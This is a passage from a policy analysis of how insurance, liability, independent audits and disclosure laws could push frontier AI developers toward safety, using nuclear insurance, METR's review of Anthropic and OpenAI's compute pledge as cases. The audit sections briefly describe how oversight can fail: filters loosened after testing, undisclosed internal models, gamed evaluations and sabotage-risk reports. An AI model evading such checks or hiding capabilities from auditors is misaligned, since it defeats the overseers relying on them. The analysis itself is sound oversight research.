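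Ben-Shahar and Logue also assume that insurers are well informed, since insurers question applicants, inspect sites and pool claims data. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, doubt this will hold for AI because there is so little loss data. They expect insurers to set premiums by revenue and industry, so spending more on safety would not lower a developer's premium.

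Insurers must also know which precautions work. US car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests new cars, but AI has no equivalent test that experts agree on. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff predict that insurers will instead require symbolic safeguards and hire lawyers, which reduces what customers owe without reducing harm. Cyber insurers did help make multi-factor authentication standard, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, but that was a well-understood control.

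Ben-Shahar and Logue compare a premium to a tax equal to the harm that a customer is expected to cause. The comparison holds only if the insurer pays for all of that harm, a premise that matters most for catastrophes. A liability insurer pays nothing unless the law holds its customer responsible, which is why comments in the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025) warn that insurance probably won't work without liability. Even then, the insurer pays only up to the policy limit.

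### How a policy limit weakens the incentive

Suppose that an inspection, with the repairs that follow, lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp. If the disaster would cost L and the policy limit is M, the insurer saves this much a year on average:

Δp × min(L, M)

Here min(L, M) is the smaller of the two amounts. The inspection pays for itself only if the saving is greater than its cost.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 0.1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss, and its policy limit is $300 million, the highest figure reported for OpenAI's cover. The insurer's expected payout is $300,000 a year, and society's expected loss is $100 million. Inspections that halved the chance of the loss would save the insurer $150,000 a year and society $50 million. If they cost $1 million a year, society would gain fifty times that amount, but an insurer that paid for them would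 lose $850,000 a year.

The insurer gains nothing from making a disaster smaller. If a faster way of shutting down a model cut the loss from $100 billion to $10 billion, society would save $90 million a year on average, but the insurer would still owe $300 million after a disaster.

The result depends on how the cover is arranged:

| Change to the example | What insurers save each year by halving the chance |
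|---|---|
| None | $150,000 |
| The limit rises to $2 billion | $1 million |
| The limit rises to $20 billion | $10 million |
| Ten insurers share the $300 million policy equally | $15,000 each |
| One pool gives five such developers $300 million each | $750,000 |
| The same flaw also causes $10 million of small claims a year | $5.15 million |

Higher coverage limits give insurers more reason to inspect, but commercial insurers can't offer enough cover to make their incentive match society's. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* estimates that they could offer one company at most about $20 billion, and even that would make their incentive to inspect only a fifth as strong as society's.

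Sharing one policy among ten insurers weakens the incentive to inspect if each has to do its own checks. If one inspects on behalf of all ten, the figure is again $150,000. A pool that covers several developers can do better, because it can spread the cost of designing a test over all of them.

Small claims change an insurer's incentive to prevent catastrophe the most. Suppose a developer's agents exceed their permissions and delete customers' files 200 times a year, at $50,000 a time. If the same flaw could also cause a catastrophe, an insurer that halves the number of incidents to save $5 million a year also makes the catastrophe less likely. But the insurer might find it cheaper to make customers keep backups, which would reduce the claims and leave the flaw in place. Some dangers, such as a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, may produce no small claims.

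An insurer has a stronger reason to inspect before it sells a policy. Cristian Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that insurers told him they might charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophic cover. At 6%, the premium for the $300 million policy in the example would be $18 million. If one applicant in ten is so careless that its yearly chance of a disaster is 10%, the insurer would expect to pay out $30 million on that applicant's policy and lose $12 million. An inspection that always identified careless applicants would therefore be worth an average of $1.2 million per applicant. As with cyber insurance, though, turning away a careless developer protects the public only if the developer can't operate without cover.

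The formula also leaves out the insurer's fear of going bankrupt. Trout cites studies in which insurance seems to have reduced severe pollution, such as leaks from underground storage tanks, while its effect on small, frequent pollution was weak or even harmful. This supports the idea that insurers try harder when a single claim could ruin them. A $300 million claim wouldn't ruin a large insurer, especially if it had shared the policy with other insurers.

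### Developers that can't pay for the harm they cause

A company is judgment-proof if it owns too little to pay for the harm it causes. Its assets then limit its incentive to take care, just as the policy limit does for an insurer. It also has little reason to buy enough insurance, because it would be paying premiums to cover losses its victims would otherwise bear.

In 2025 Trout tested whether frontier developers could pay an unexpected $20 billion. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could. Many startups probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have managed it, but only if investors had put in more money.

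That result is out of date for Anthropic. Trout used a valuation of about $60 billion, but investors valued the company at $1.5 trillion when it went public. A $20 billion judgment would take about 8% of the $248 billion in cash estimated earlier. A $100 billion judgment would leave $148 billion, roughly twice what Anthropic owes under its commitments in the year after September 2026. Anthropic could probably survive even the larger judgment, unless the disaster also drove away its customers and lenders.

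A $1 trillion loss would be four times the company's cash, and its stock market value wouldn't cover the rest, because the shares would collapse on the news. The richest developers can now pay for losses in the tens of billions of dollars, but not for the worst disasters, and smaller developers may be unable to pay for much smaller losses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* points out that a company certain to go bankrupt has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets.

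### How nuclear insurers came to inspect

Nuclear power is the closest precedent for insuring a rare, very large accident. In the 1950s, US power companies wouldn't build reactors without affordable insurance, and insurers wouldn't provide it. *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power* (Gudgel, 2023) describes the partnership between government, insurers and power companies that followed. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required reactor owners to carry insurance, capped their liability, and promised government money for losses above the insurance.

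Reactor owners now buy $500 million of private liability insurance, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute through payments called retrospective premiums. The Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the maximum at about $158 million per reactor, or roughly $15 billion for the 95 reactors covered.

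The private layer comes from American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool that insurance companies formed to share the risk. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* reports that ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants regularly and adds a surcharge to the premium if a plant does badly. Its ratings correlate with the government regulator's findings.

Insurers also seem to have judged the danger better than the government did. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious core damage about once every 400 years of a reactor's operation, while the leading official report had estimated once every 20,000 years. For 100 reactors, those rates would mean an accident every four years or every 200 years, respectively. A 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' figure more accurate, though a high premium can also reflect caution or a lack of competition.

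The formula helps explain why ANI inspects despite its limit. If core damage happened once in 400 reactor-years and always used up the full $500 million limit, halving the chance would save ANI $625,000 a year per reactor, or about $59 million for 95 reactors. This overstates the saving, since many accidents would cost outsiders much less. But ANI can use the same engineers and methods at dozens of similar plants, and no competitor can take its customers after it has made them safer.

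ANI's inspections didn't prevent the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Afterwards, plant owners realised that one careless company could turn the public against all of them and set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. INPO grades each plant and relies mainly on peer pressure. The industry also has a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which its customers own. An owner must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's inspections affect the premium.

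NEIL covers damage to the nuclear plants themselves, so it has a financial stake that a liability insurer lacks. American Nuclear Insurers reinsures part of that risk. A meltdown can destroy a reactor worth billions even if nobody outside the plant is hurt, so NEIL's members have reason to prevent one whatever the courts decide about liability.

Retrospective premiums seem to have done much less. Congress introduced them in 1975, but Trout notes that owners didn't build an effective system for policing each other until after Three Mile Island. This may be because the owner of the reactor that failed pays only a small share of the damage. If an accident costs $9.5 billion more than the private insurance covers, owners owe $100 million for each of the 95 reactors, so that owner pays about 1% of the excess. Legal Planet's *Risk Subsidies and the Future of Nuclear Power in the U.S* (2016) argues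 that this pooling leaves owners no incentive to consider the dangers of their own plants. That is a fair criticism of the retrospective premiums, but it goes too far as a claim about owners' incentives overall, because a careless owner still faces ANI's surcharges and the loss of its reactor.

Owners may also be unable to pay when payment is due. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation*, a 2004 report by Congress's audit office, examined plants owned by limited liability companies, whose parent companies may not have to cover their debts. The scheme could therefore have the same judgment-proof problem it was meant to solve.

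Inspection of nuclear plants thus came from a private insurer with a monopoly and, after an accident, from owners who feared for their industry and their own property. A few competing AI developers would find this hard to copy. Most US power companies had regional monopolies at the time and lost little by showing each other how they ran their plants. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and an inspector from one could learn the other's most valuable secrets. Antitrust law may also restrict what they can agree on.

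INPO could also rely on the government's power over plant owners. According to Trout, it once forced out two senior executives at a plant owner by sharing damaging information with the regulator, which could revoke the company's licence. US frontier developers don't need a federal licence to train or release a model. A model that causes a disaster may also leave its developer's data centres intact, in which case a mutual like NEIL would have no comparable property loss to prevent.

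One advantage of having few members is that each would have much more reason to watch the others. If five developers shared a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion, whereas a member with a 1% share would owe $1 billion.

### Compulsory insurance for frontier developers

Trout proposes a law that would recreate the useful parts of the nuclear system. Only the few frontier developers would have to buy insurance, and only for named catastrophic risks, with a coverage limit of at least $2 billion. The policy couldn't exclude attacks on infrastructure or assistance with weapons, and a developer couldn't meet the requirement through an insurer it owns.

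Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover much above $500 million. Under his proposal, the government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual insurer, and threaten to make insurers form a joint pool if they didn't, as insurers did for nuclear power. Either would probably have a monopoly, so it would keep the benefit of any safety research it paid for. But where developers are liable only for negligence, a monopoly insurer could keep claims down by keeping the industry's safety standards low, because courts often judge negligence by the industry's usual practice. Trout prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

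Trout works for AIUC, the AI insurance startup described earlier, which could gain from such a law, though he says the company didn't fund the research. But he warns against a broad requirement with low limits, which would create many more customers for startups like AIUC while doing little for safety. He also gives the judgment-proof problem less weight as a reason for a requirement than competition, overconfidence and the tendency of rivals to copy safety research they didn't pay for. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

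The main objection, from Schwarcz and Wolff, is that insurers can't tell which developers are safer. Trout replies that an insurer can require particular safeguards as a condition of cover, even if it can't price each one. A rough premium based on a company's size could also discourage the company from releasing models too quickly. This reply is reasonable for known safeguards, but an insurer that required the wrong ones could give false reassurance. The low policy limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to reduce the risk. In the invented example, a $2 billion policy justifies the insurer spending at most $1 million a year to halve the risk, which is 2% of the benefit to society. Five such policies might fund a small team of specialists.

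Trout, Rajiv Dattani and Rune Kvist make a more popular version of the case in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*. Dattani and Kvist co-founded AIUC, and Trout was consulting for it. They note that Benjamin Franklin's fire insurance in Philadelphia rewarded safer building, and think insurance could also reward safer AI. But fires are common enough for an insurer to learn from them, and a fire policy can cover most of a house's value. An insurer that prevents a fire therefore saves most of the loss, whereas the insurer in the AI example saves 0.3% of it.

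### Larger damages after smaller accidents

Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* describes law professor Gabriel Weil's proposal for AI liability. Courts would treat frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting with dynamite. If a smaller accident revealed a danger of harm too large for anyone to compensate, the developer would pay punitive damages to account for that larger danger.

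Suppose the same flaw gives a model a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster and a 1% chance of causing a $100 million accident. The expected loss from the disaster is $1 billion. To make the developer pay that amount on average, a court would have to add $100 billion ($1 billion ÷ 0.01) to the damages for the smaller accident. The developer would then have a strong reason to fix the flaw before either happened.

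Courts would struggle to do this. The judge or jury would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that never occurred, and a tenfold error would change the award by $90 billion. The Supreme Court also said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, and here they would be 1,000 times the compensation. Legislators might be able to create a different kind of penalty, but someone would still have to estimate the probability.

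According to Trout, Weil would also require insurance that pays only after the developer's own assets are gone. This limits moral hazard by keeping the developer's money at risk. It could work for a small company, but Anthropic's policy would start paying only after around $248 billion in losses, and a further $20 billion of cover would make little difference at that point.

Liability also does little to encourage safety research that benefits every developer. A supporter of liability concedes this in an essay published by the Institute for Law & AI, calling safety research a public good that companies tend to underfund because others can use the results without paying.

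### A federal backstop and licensed verifiers

*The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, raises a different concern, that businesses will stop adopting AI if they can't insure it. It calls for Congress to prepare in stages a backstop, modelled on Price-Anderson, for losses too large and too closely linked for private insurers to cover.

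A backstop might persuade insurers to return, but it wouldn't by itself give them more reason to inspect, because the government would pay for losses above their limits. If Congress also copied the nuclear cap on liability, it could weaken the developer's incentive to reduce risk. In the invented example, a developer rich enough to pay the full $100 billion would save $50 million a year by halving the risk. With its liability capped at $15 billion, it would save $7.5 million a year. Trout suggests the government charge developers premiums based on their risk, which would restore some of the incentive if officials could estimate that risk.

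CSIS also proposes a national database of AI incidents and says its other recommendations depend on it. The database would supply some of the data that Schwarcz and Wolff say is missing. It would be most useful for frequent failures and for disasters that share a cause with them, and much less useful for a disaster with no smaller precedents.

Its proposal for government-licensed verifiers deals more directly with the cost of inspection. If ten insurers each stood to save $150,000 from a $1 million inspection, none would pay for it alone, but if they shared one verifier's work, they would save a combined $500,000 after paying for it. However, verifiers might compete by being cheap and undemanding. An AIUC employee, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, raises the possibility that outside verification will become box-ticking. Licensing would prevent that only if the government checked the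 verifiers' work and withdrew licences from those that missed serious problems.

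## Outside audits as evidence for investors and insurers

A bank that lends to a manufacturer usually relies on accounts checked by an outside auditor rather than counting the warehouse stock itself. Similarly, in a frontier AI audit, a team of independent specialists would use non-public information to check a developer's safety and security claims. The developer could show its secrets to that one team without showing them to shareholders such as Google, which also compete with it.

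Sharing an auditor would save investors money, as sharing a verifier would for insurers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that an audit lasting several months might cost $1 million or more. An insurer paying alone could probably still afford it, since a $1 million audit would cost about 6% of the $18 million premium in the earlier example of a $300 million policy. But if investors share an auditor, any mistake it makes could mislead all of them.

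### What auditors would need to see

Brundage and colleagues distinguish verification, which means checking whether a specific claim is true (such as a figure for the computing power used in training), from evaluation, which means measuring or analysing how a system or organisation performs. They want audits to include both, because a developer could keep every promise in a weak safety framework and pass an audit that only verified its claims.

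Auditors need a standard to measure a developer against, and no sufficiently detailed standard for frontier AI is universally accepted. Two competent auditors could therefore disagree about the same developer, as ESG rating agencies do about the same company.

The proposed audits cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. Auditors would examine the models and the software around them, the computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Unexplained use of computing power could reveal a model that the company had not told them about. Interviews and decision records help auditors judge how far to trust the company's documents.

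An audit this broad is expensive, but a narrow one can be wrong about the company even if it is right about the product it examined. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error and describe several ways it can happen. An auditor might test the public chatbot while staff use a more capable internal model with wider permissions. The developer might loosen a filter after the test. Safeguards that work separately might fail when an agent carries out a long series of actions. The public product might be secure while the servers that hold the model weights are not. Some of these errors may not matter to a customer who uses only the chatbot, but they can matter to an investor, who owns part of the whole company.

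### The four AI Assurance Levels

The AI Assurance Levels (AALs) describe how much confidence an audit supports. Each level includes the access of the levels below it.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the reader still has to trust | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, with some filters switched off; a few internal documents | Most of the company's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
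| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to models' internals; samples of logs; computing records; interviews across departments | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any decision | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Several million dollars a year |
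| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; unannounced inspections by several independent teams | That nobody has found an unknown way to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level of practice in January 2026. They recommended it as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They judged AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible, but thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if developers and funders soon invested heavily.

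The gap between the second and third levels matters most to an investor. An AAL-2 auditor can repeat a sample of the company's tests and confirm that it followed its release procedure for a particular model. That would expose carelessness and selective reporting, but probably not a determined fraud like the one that ruined many investors in FTX.

Brundage and colleagues consider METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) one of the first AAL-1 audits. Three METR employees are among the many co-authors of their AAL paper, so this classification is not fully independent. Anthropic gave the reviewers both redacted and unredacted drafts of its argument that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR acknowledged that its methods would not withstand a developer that tried to game them.

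### METR's measurement of AI research at Anthropic

In May 2026, METR criticised Anthropic's February Risk Report partly for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. That summer, METR began measuring the speed-up from inside the company.

METR's project ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). That is roughly half a year of one person's work. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also shared forecasts for a future model, according to a passage from METR's report quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

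*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR neither asked for nor received access to try unreleased models itself, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. Investors would have found that check useful, because a company can easily exaggerate how much it spends on safety. The project's length and number of interviews resemble those of an AAL-2 audit, but an audit at that level would also test the models and cover many more subjects.

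Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Well-specified tasks have a clear goal and a result that someone can check. The team said a rate of 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one would not have surprised it.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. After October 2025 the score rose 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the speedup.

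METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. On a simple reading, if the pace has doubled, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help. In informal polls, employees estimated on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this as very loose evidence.

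### The public and private versions of the August report

METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public statements with its private writing. The August Risk Report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Retail investors could read this claim in Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), which appeared on a brokerage's news feed.

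Brinsa reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

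Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate of 1.97, which is below 2. But a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its pace. No outsider with only the public report could have known how close the estimate was to 2, and investors waited about 12 weeks to learn this from METR.

### What an investor could conclude from the public version

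Much of METR's best evidence remains secret. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe publicly, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, defended the redactions but acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check.

An investor could still reasonably conclude that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research a good deal, and that an informed outsider considered the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July to be low. Some public data supports the first conclusion, but the second depends mostly on METR's judgement.

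The public figures don't show whether Anthropic had reached its own threshold of twice the baseline pace, because the interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below two. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra, a METR employee, as saying that the company appeared to have crossed it already, though she did not present this as METR's official view. Anthropic declared the threshold met five days after METR's report, but it based this on expected progress.

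Mowshowitz also infers that METR had a stronger case than it could publish. That is plausible, since the redacted evidence was the most informative. But an investor who raised the estimate to allow for that evidence would be double-counting it, because METR had already taken it into account when it settled on "about twice".

The finding is also narrower than the news coverage suggested. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but METR's estimate was for well-specified tasks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, cautions that the estimate may not apply to more complex real-world work. An underwriter would also need to know how often safeguards fail and what the failures cost, which METR did not measure.

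### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside large banks, and committed Anthropic to the plan regardless of what its competitors did.

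The arrangement began in October with six METR employees, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). They have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the consultancy Accenture, and has held early talks with the AI company Hugging Face.

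The embedded team's terms are better for outside readers than those of the research assessment, in which Anthropic could redact any non-public information. Anthropic says it can't veto what the embedded team publishes and can demand redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. Redactions may still hide important evidence, because details of model architecture could matter to a safety conclusion.

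METR is a weaker check on Anthropic than supervisors are on a bank. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic socially, and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Bank supervisors can impose penalties and the bank can't dismiss them, whereas METR can only publish. Publishing could still be a serious sanction for a listed company, since shareholders would want to know why an evaluator had left or complained, but it would work only if METR was willing to lose its access.

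Access also makes an evaluator a target for attackers. In *Update on Security at METR*, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for accessing public models in March, and had probed its systems in May and tried and failed to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses. A developer therefore has a legitimate reason to ask how well an auditor protects confidential information before sharing any.

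### What the new laws will show investors and insurers

State laws increasingly require developers to disclose safety information, but mainly to the public and to officials. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 for frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*).

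| Measure | Main duty | Who receives the information | What investors and insurers see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and reports on new models; report serious incidents within 15 days | The public receives the framework and model reports; the state's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports | The published documents, which must describe any use of outside evaluators |
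| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | The public receives the framework; the state receives incident reports | The framework and anything the state releases |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Duties similar to California's, plus an annual independent audit from 2028 | The audited developer, before any wider disclosure | Any part of the audit that becomes public |
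| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026 | Hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026 | The company that hires the auditor | Whatever the company chooses to release |

California exempts incident reports from its public records law, so a shareholder can't get one from the state. An insurer can require the developer to provide copies as a condition of coverage, which may be the easiest way for insurers to benefit from these laws. The developer will already have written the report, and lying to the state about an incident would be riskier than leaving it off an insurance form.

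The audits in Illinois could give insurers evidence they can compare from year to year, but the first is more than a year away. The value of that evidence will depend on what the auditors must examine. An auditor who only checks whether a developer followed its own framework verifies the company's claims without evaluating whether the framework is any good.

The White House Accord will take effect much sooner. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to choose an external auditor by December. The commitments are voluntary. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so companies have to choose auditors before they know the standards. By January, investors should be able to find out whether a company has hired an auditor, but not necessarily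 how much access the auditor has.

### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the research assessment, but it used Anthropic's models for free. It also depends on Anthropic for access, and acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to developers. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. Gyges cites METR's further disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

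Most commercial auditors would have the same conflict of interest that credit rating agencies had before 2008, because the company they audit would pay them. Banks paid the agencies to rate the mortgage securities they created, and could take their business to a more lenient agency. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found in 2011 that Moody's had eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it rated triple-A in 2006. Investors had kept buying these securities, partly because regulations and fund rules relied on the ratings.

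Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than the audit. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron as an example of what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients, but the fee was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue of around $9 billion. The pressure was on the partners and the office in Houston, for whom Enron was an enormous client.

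A limit on each client's share of an audit firm's revenue would therefore have missed the problem at Andersen. It would also be hard to apply to frontier AI. In other industries the limit is typically 10% or 15%. A firm needs at least ten clients to keep each at or below 10%, and the Future of Life Institute's index includes only nine developers. An AI auditor would need other kinds of client or a higher limit.

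Insurers could choose and pay the auditors instead. An underwriter risking its own money has good reason to want an honest audit. But an insurer also earns premiums by selling policies, and a startup that hopes to create a market may care more about growth than about losses its partners will bear. The insurance startup AIUC is a donor to AVERI, the auditing research institute that Miles Brundage leads, and two AIUC employees helped write the AAL paper. The paper recommends that governments require frontier developers they buy from to have explicit insurance for AI risks. AIUC sells such insurance, though to businesses that use AI agents.

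Because of these ties, an investor shouldn't count support from AVERI and AIUC as two independent endorsements of auditing. The ties don't make the argument wrong, however. The paper discloses its authors' employers and says that most authors don't necessarily endorse every claim.

### Remedies for the conflict of interest

The best evidence on changing who chooses and pays auditors comes from an experiment on pollution audits at 473 industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described by Esther Duflo and colleagues in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Ordinarily, each plant hired its own auditor. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants in this group then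 reduced their emissions.

The researchers changed several things at once, so they couldn't establish how much each contributed. They could recheck a chimney with the same instrument, but rechecking a judgement that catastrophic risk is low would be much harder. There may also be too few qualified AI auditors to assign at random.

Brundage and colleagues wanted progress towards new ways of paying auditors by the end of 2026. For AAL-3, they say someone other than the audited company must pay the auditor. They also propose a waiting period before people move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors owning shares in the company they audit. These rules would exclude many experts who have recently worked for a developer or hold its stock. They suggest using recent employees as specialist subcontractors, but a subcontractor can do most of the important work while someone else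 signs the report.

They also recommend a body to inspect the auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created after Enron. Such a body could compare auditors' methods and revoke the accreditation of careless ones. But it wouldn't make audits reliable by itself. In 2023 the PCAOB's inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence in 46% of the audits inspected, although the inspectors had deliberately chosen some of the riskier audits.

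False documents can also mislead an independent auditor. The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion in cash probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had relied for years on documents from intermediaries instead of confirming the balances directly with the bank. An AAL-1 auditor who accepts a developer's account of its own tests takes a similar risk.

### What a lender or insurer would need in an audit report

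Brundage and colleagues say every audit report should state its scope, assurance level, conclusions and reasoning. A lender or insurer that ties financial terms to the conclusion would need more precise wording. If a loan simply requires the borrower to keep its model weights secure, the two sides could argue for years about whether it did. The dispute would be much easier to settle if the contract required an AAL-2 report, no more than six months old, confirming that the borrower met a named security standard.

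For that to work, the report would have to state:

- which company, models, software versions and sites the auditor examined, and on what dates
- which standard the auditor applied, and whether the company met each part of it
- what access the auditor requested, what the company refused, and whether any conclusion depends on redacted evidence
- which changes would end the conclusion's validity, and who must report them
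- who chose and paid the auditor, and what other ties the two have
- which lenders or insurers may rely on the report.

METR's conclusions weren't written for this purpose and would fail some of these tests. METR agreed that risk from the models of 15 July was low, but a lender in November would have needed a conclusion about the models in use then. "Low" also has no agreed numerical meaning, so a court couldn't easily decide when a risk had stopped being low.

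The last item matters because an auditor's legal duty may extend only to its client. In 1931 New York's highest court ruled against Ultramares, a company that had lent money to a rubber importer after seeing a balance sheet certified by the importer's accountants. The importer was in fact insolvent, but Ultramares couldn't sue the accountants for ordinary negligence because it had no contract with them. A lender to a frontier developer would therefore want the auditor to agree in writing that the lender could rely on the report. Small nonprofit auditors may be unable to accept that liability.

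A contract that depends on an audit also puts more pressure on the auditor. In 2001 a downgrade could have forced Enron to repay billions of dollars early, and the main rating agencies kept its debt at investment grade until four days before it filed for bankruptcy. An AI auditor whose bad report would put a developer in default might similarly hesitate to issue one. A lender could reduce that pressure with a milder penalty, such as an extra quarter of a percentage point of interest ($25 million a year on a $10 billion loan) until the developer fixes the problem.

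## Five safety claims and how the truth came out

A loan that costs a developer more when it breaks a safety promise works only if the lender finds out about the breach. In five notable cases since 2023, the public has learned that a safety claim by OpenAI or Anthropic was false, incomplete or no longer in force. Both companies had large outside investors throughout.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

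On 5 July 2023 OpenAI announced a team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much smarter than themselves. The company pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by that date, the team would get 20 units, or an average of 5 a year. If the company used 100 units in the first year and doubled its use every year, the team's share would fall from 5% to about 0.6% by the fourth year.

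An investor could have noticed this on the first day, along with OpenAI's failure to say how it would calculate the 20% or how quickly the team would get it. To find out whether the team was receiving its share, the investor would have needed internal records of who used which chips. Microsoft supplied the computing power and must have known roughly how much OpenAI used, but it probably didn't know how OpenAI divided it among its teams.

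Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike wrote publicly that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". On 21 May, ten and a half months after OpenAI made its pledge, Jeremy Kahn reported in Fortune that the team had never come close to getting 20%. He cited about half a dozen people, who also said that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused the team's requests. Kahn's sources were anonymous, but Leike had complained under his own name, and OpenAI is not known to have published figures that would refute them.

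That July, five US senators asked OpenAI whether it would honour the pledge. Altman answered that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company". This was a different promise, because work on filters for the commercial chatbot could now count towards it. No investor is known to have objected, and none of the known conditions of OpenAI's funding round that October required it to report how much computing power its safety researchers used.

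### Exit agreements and reference calls

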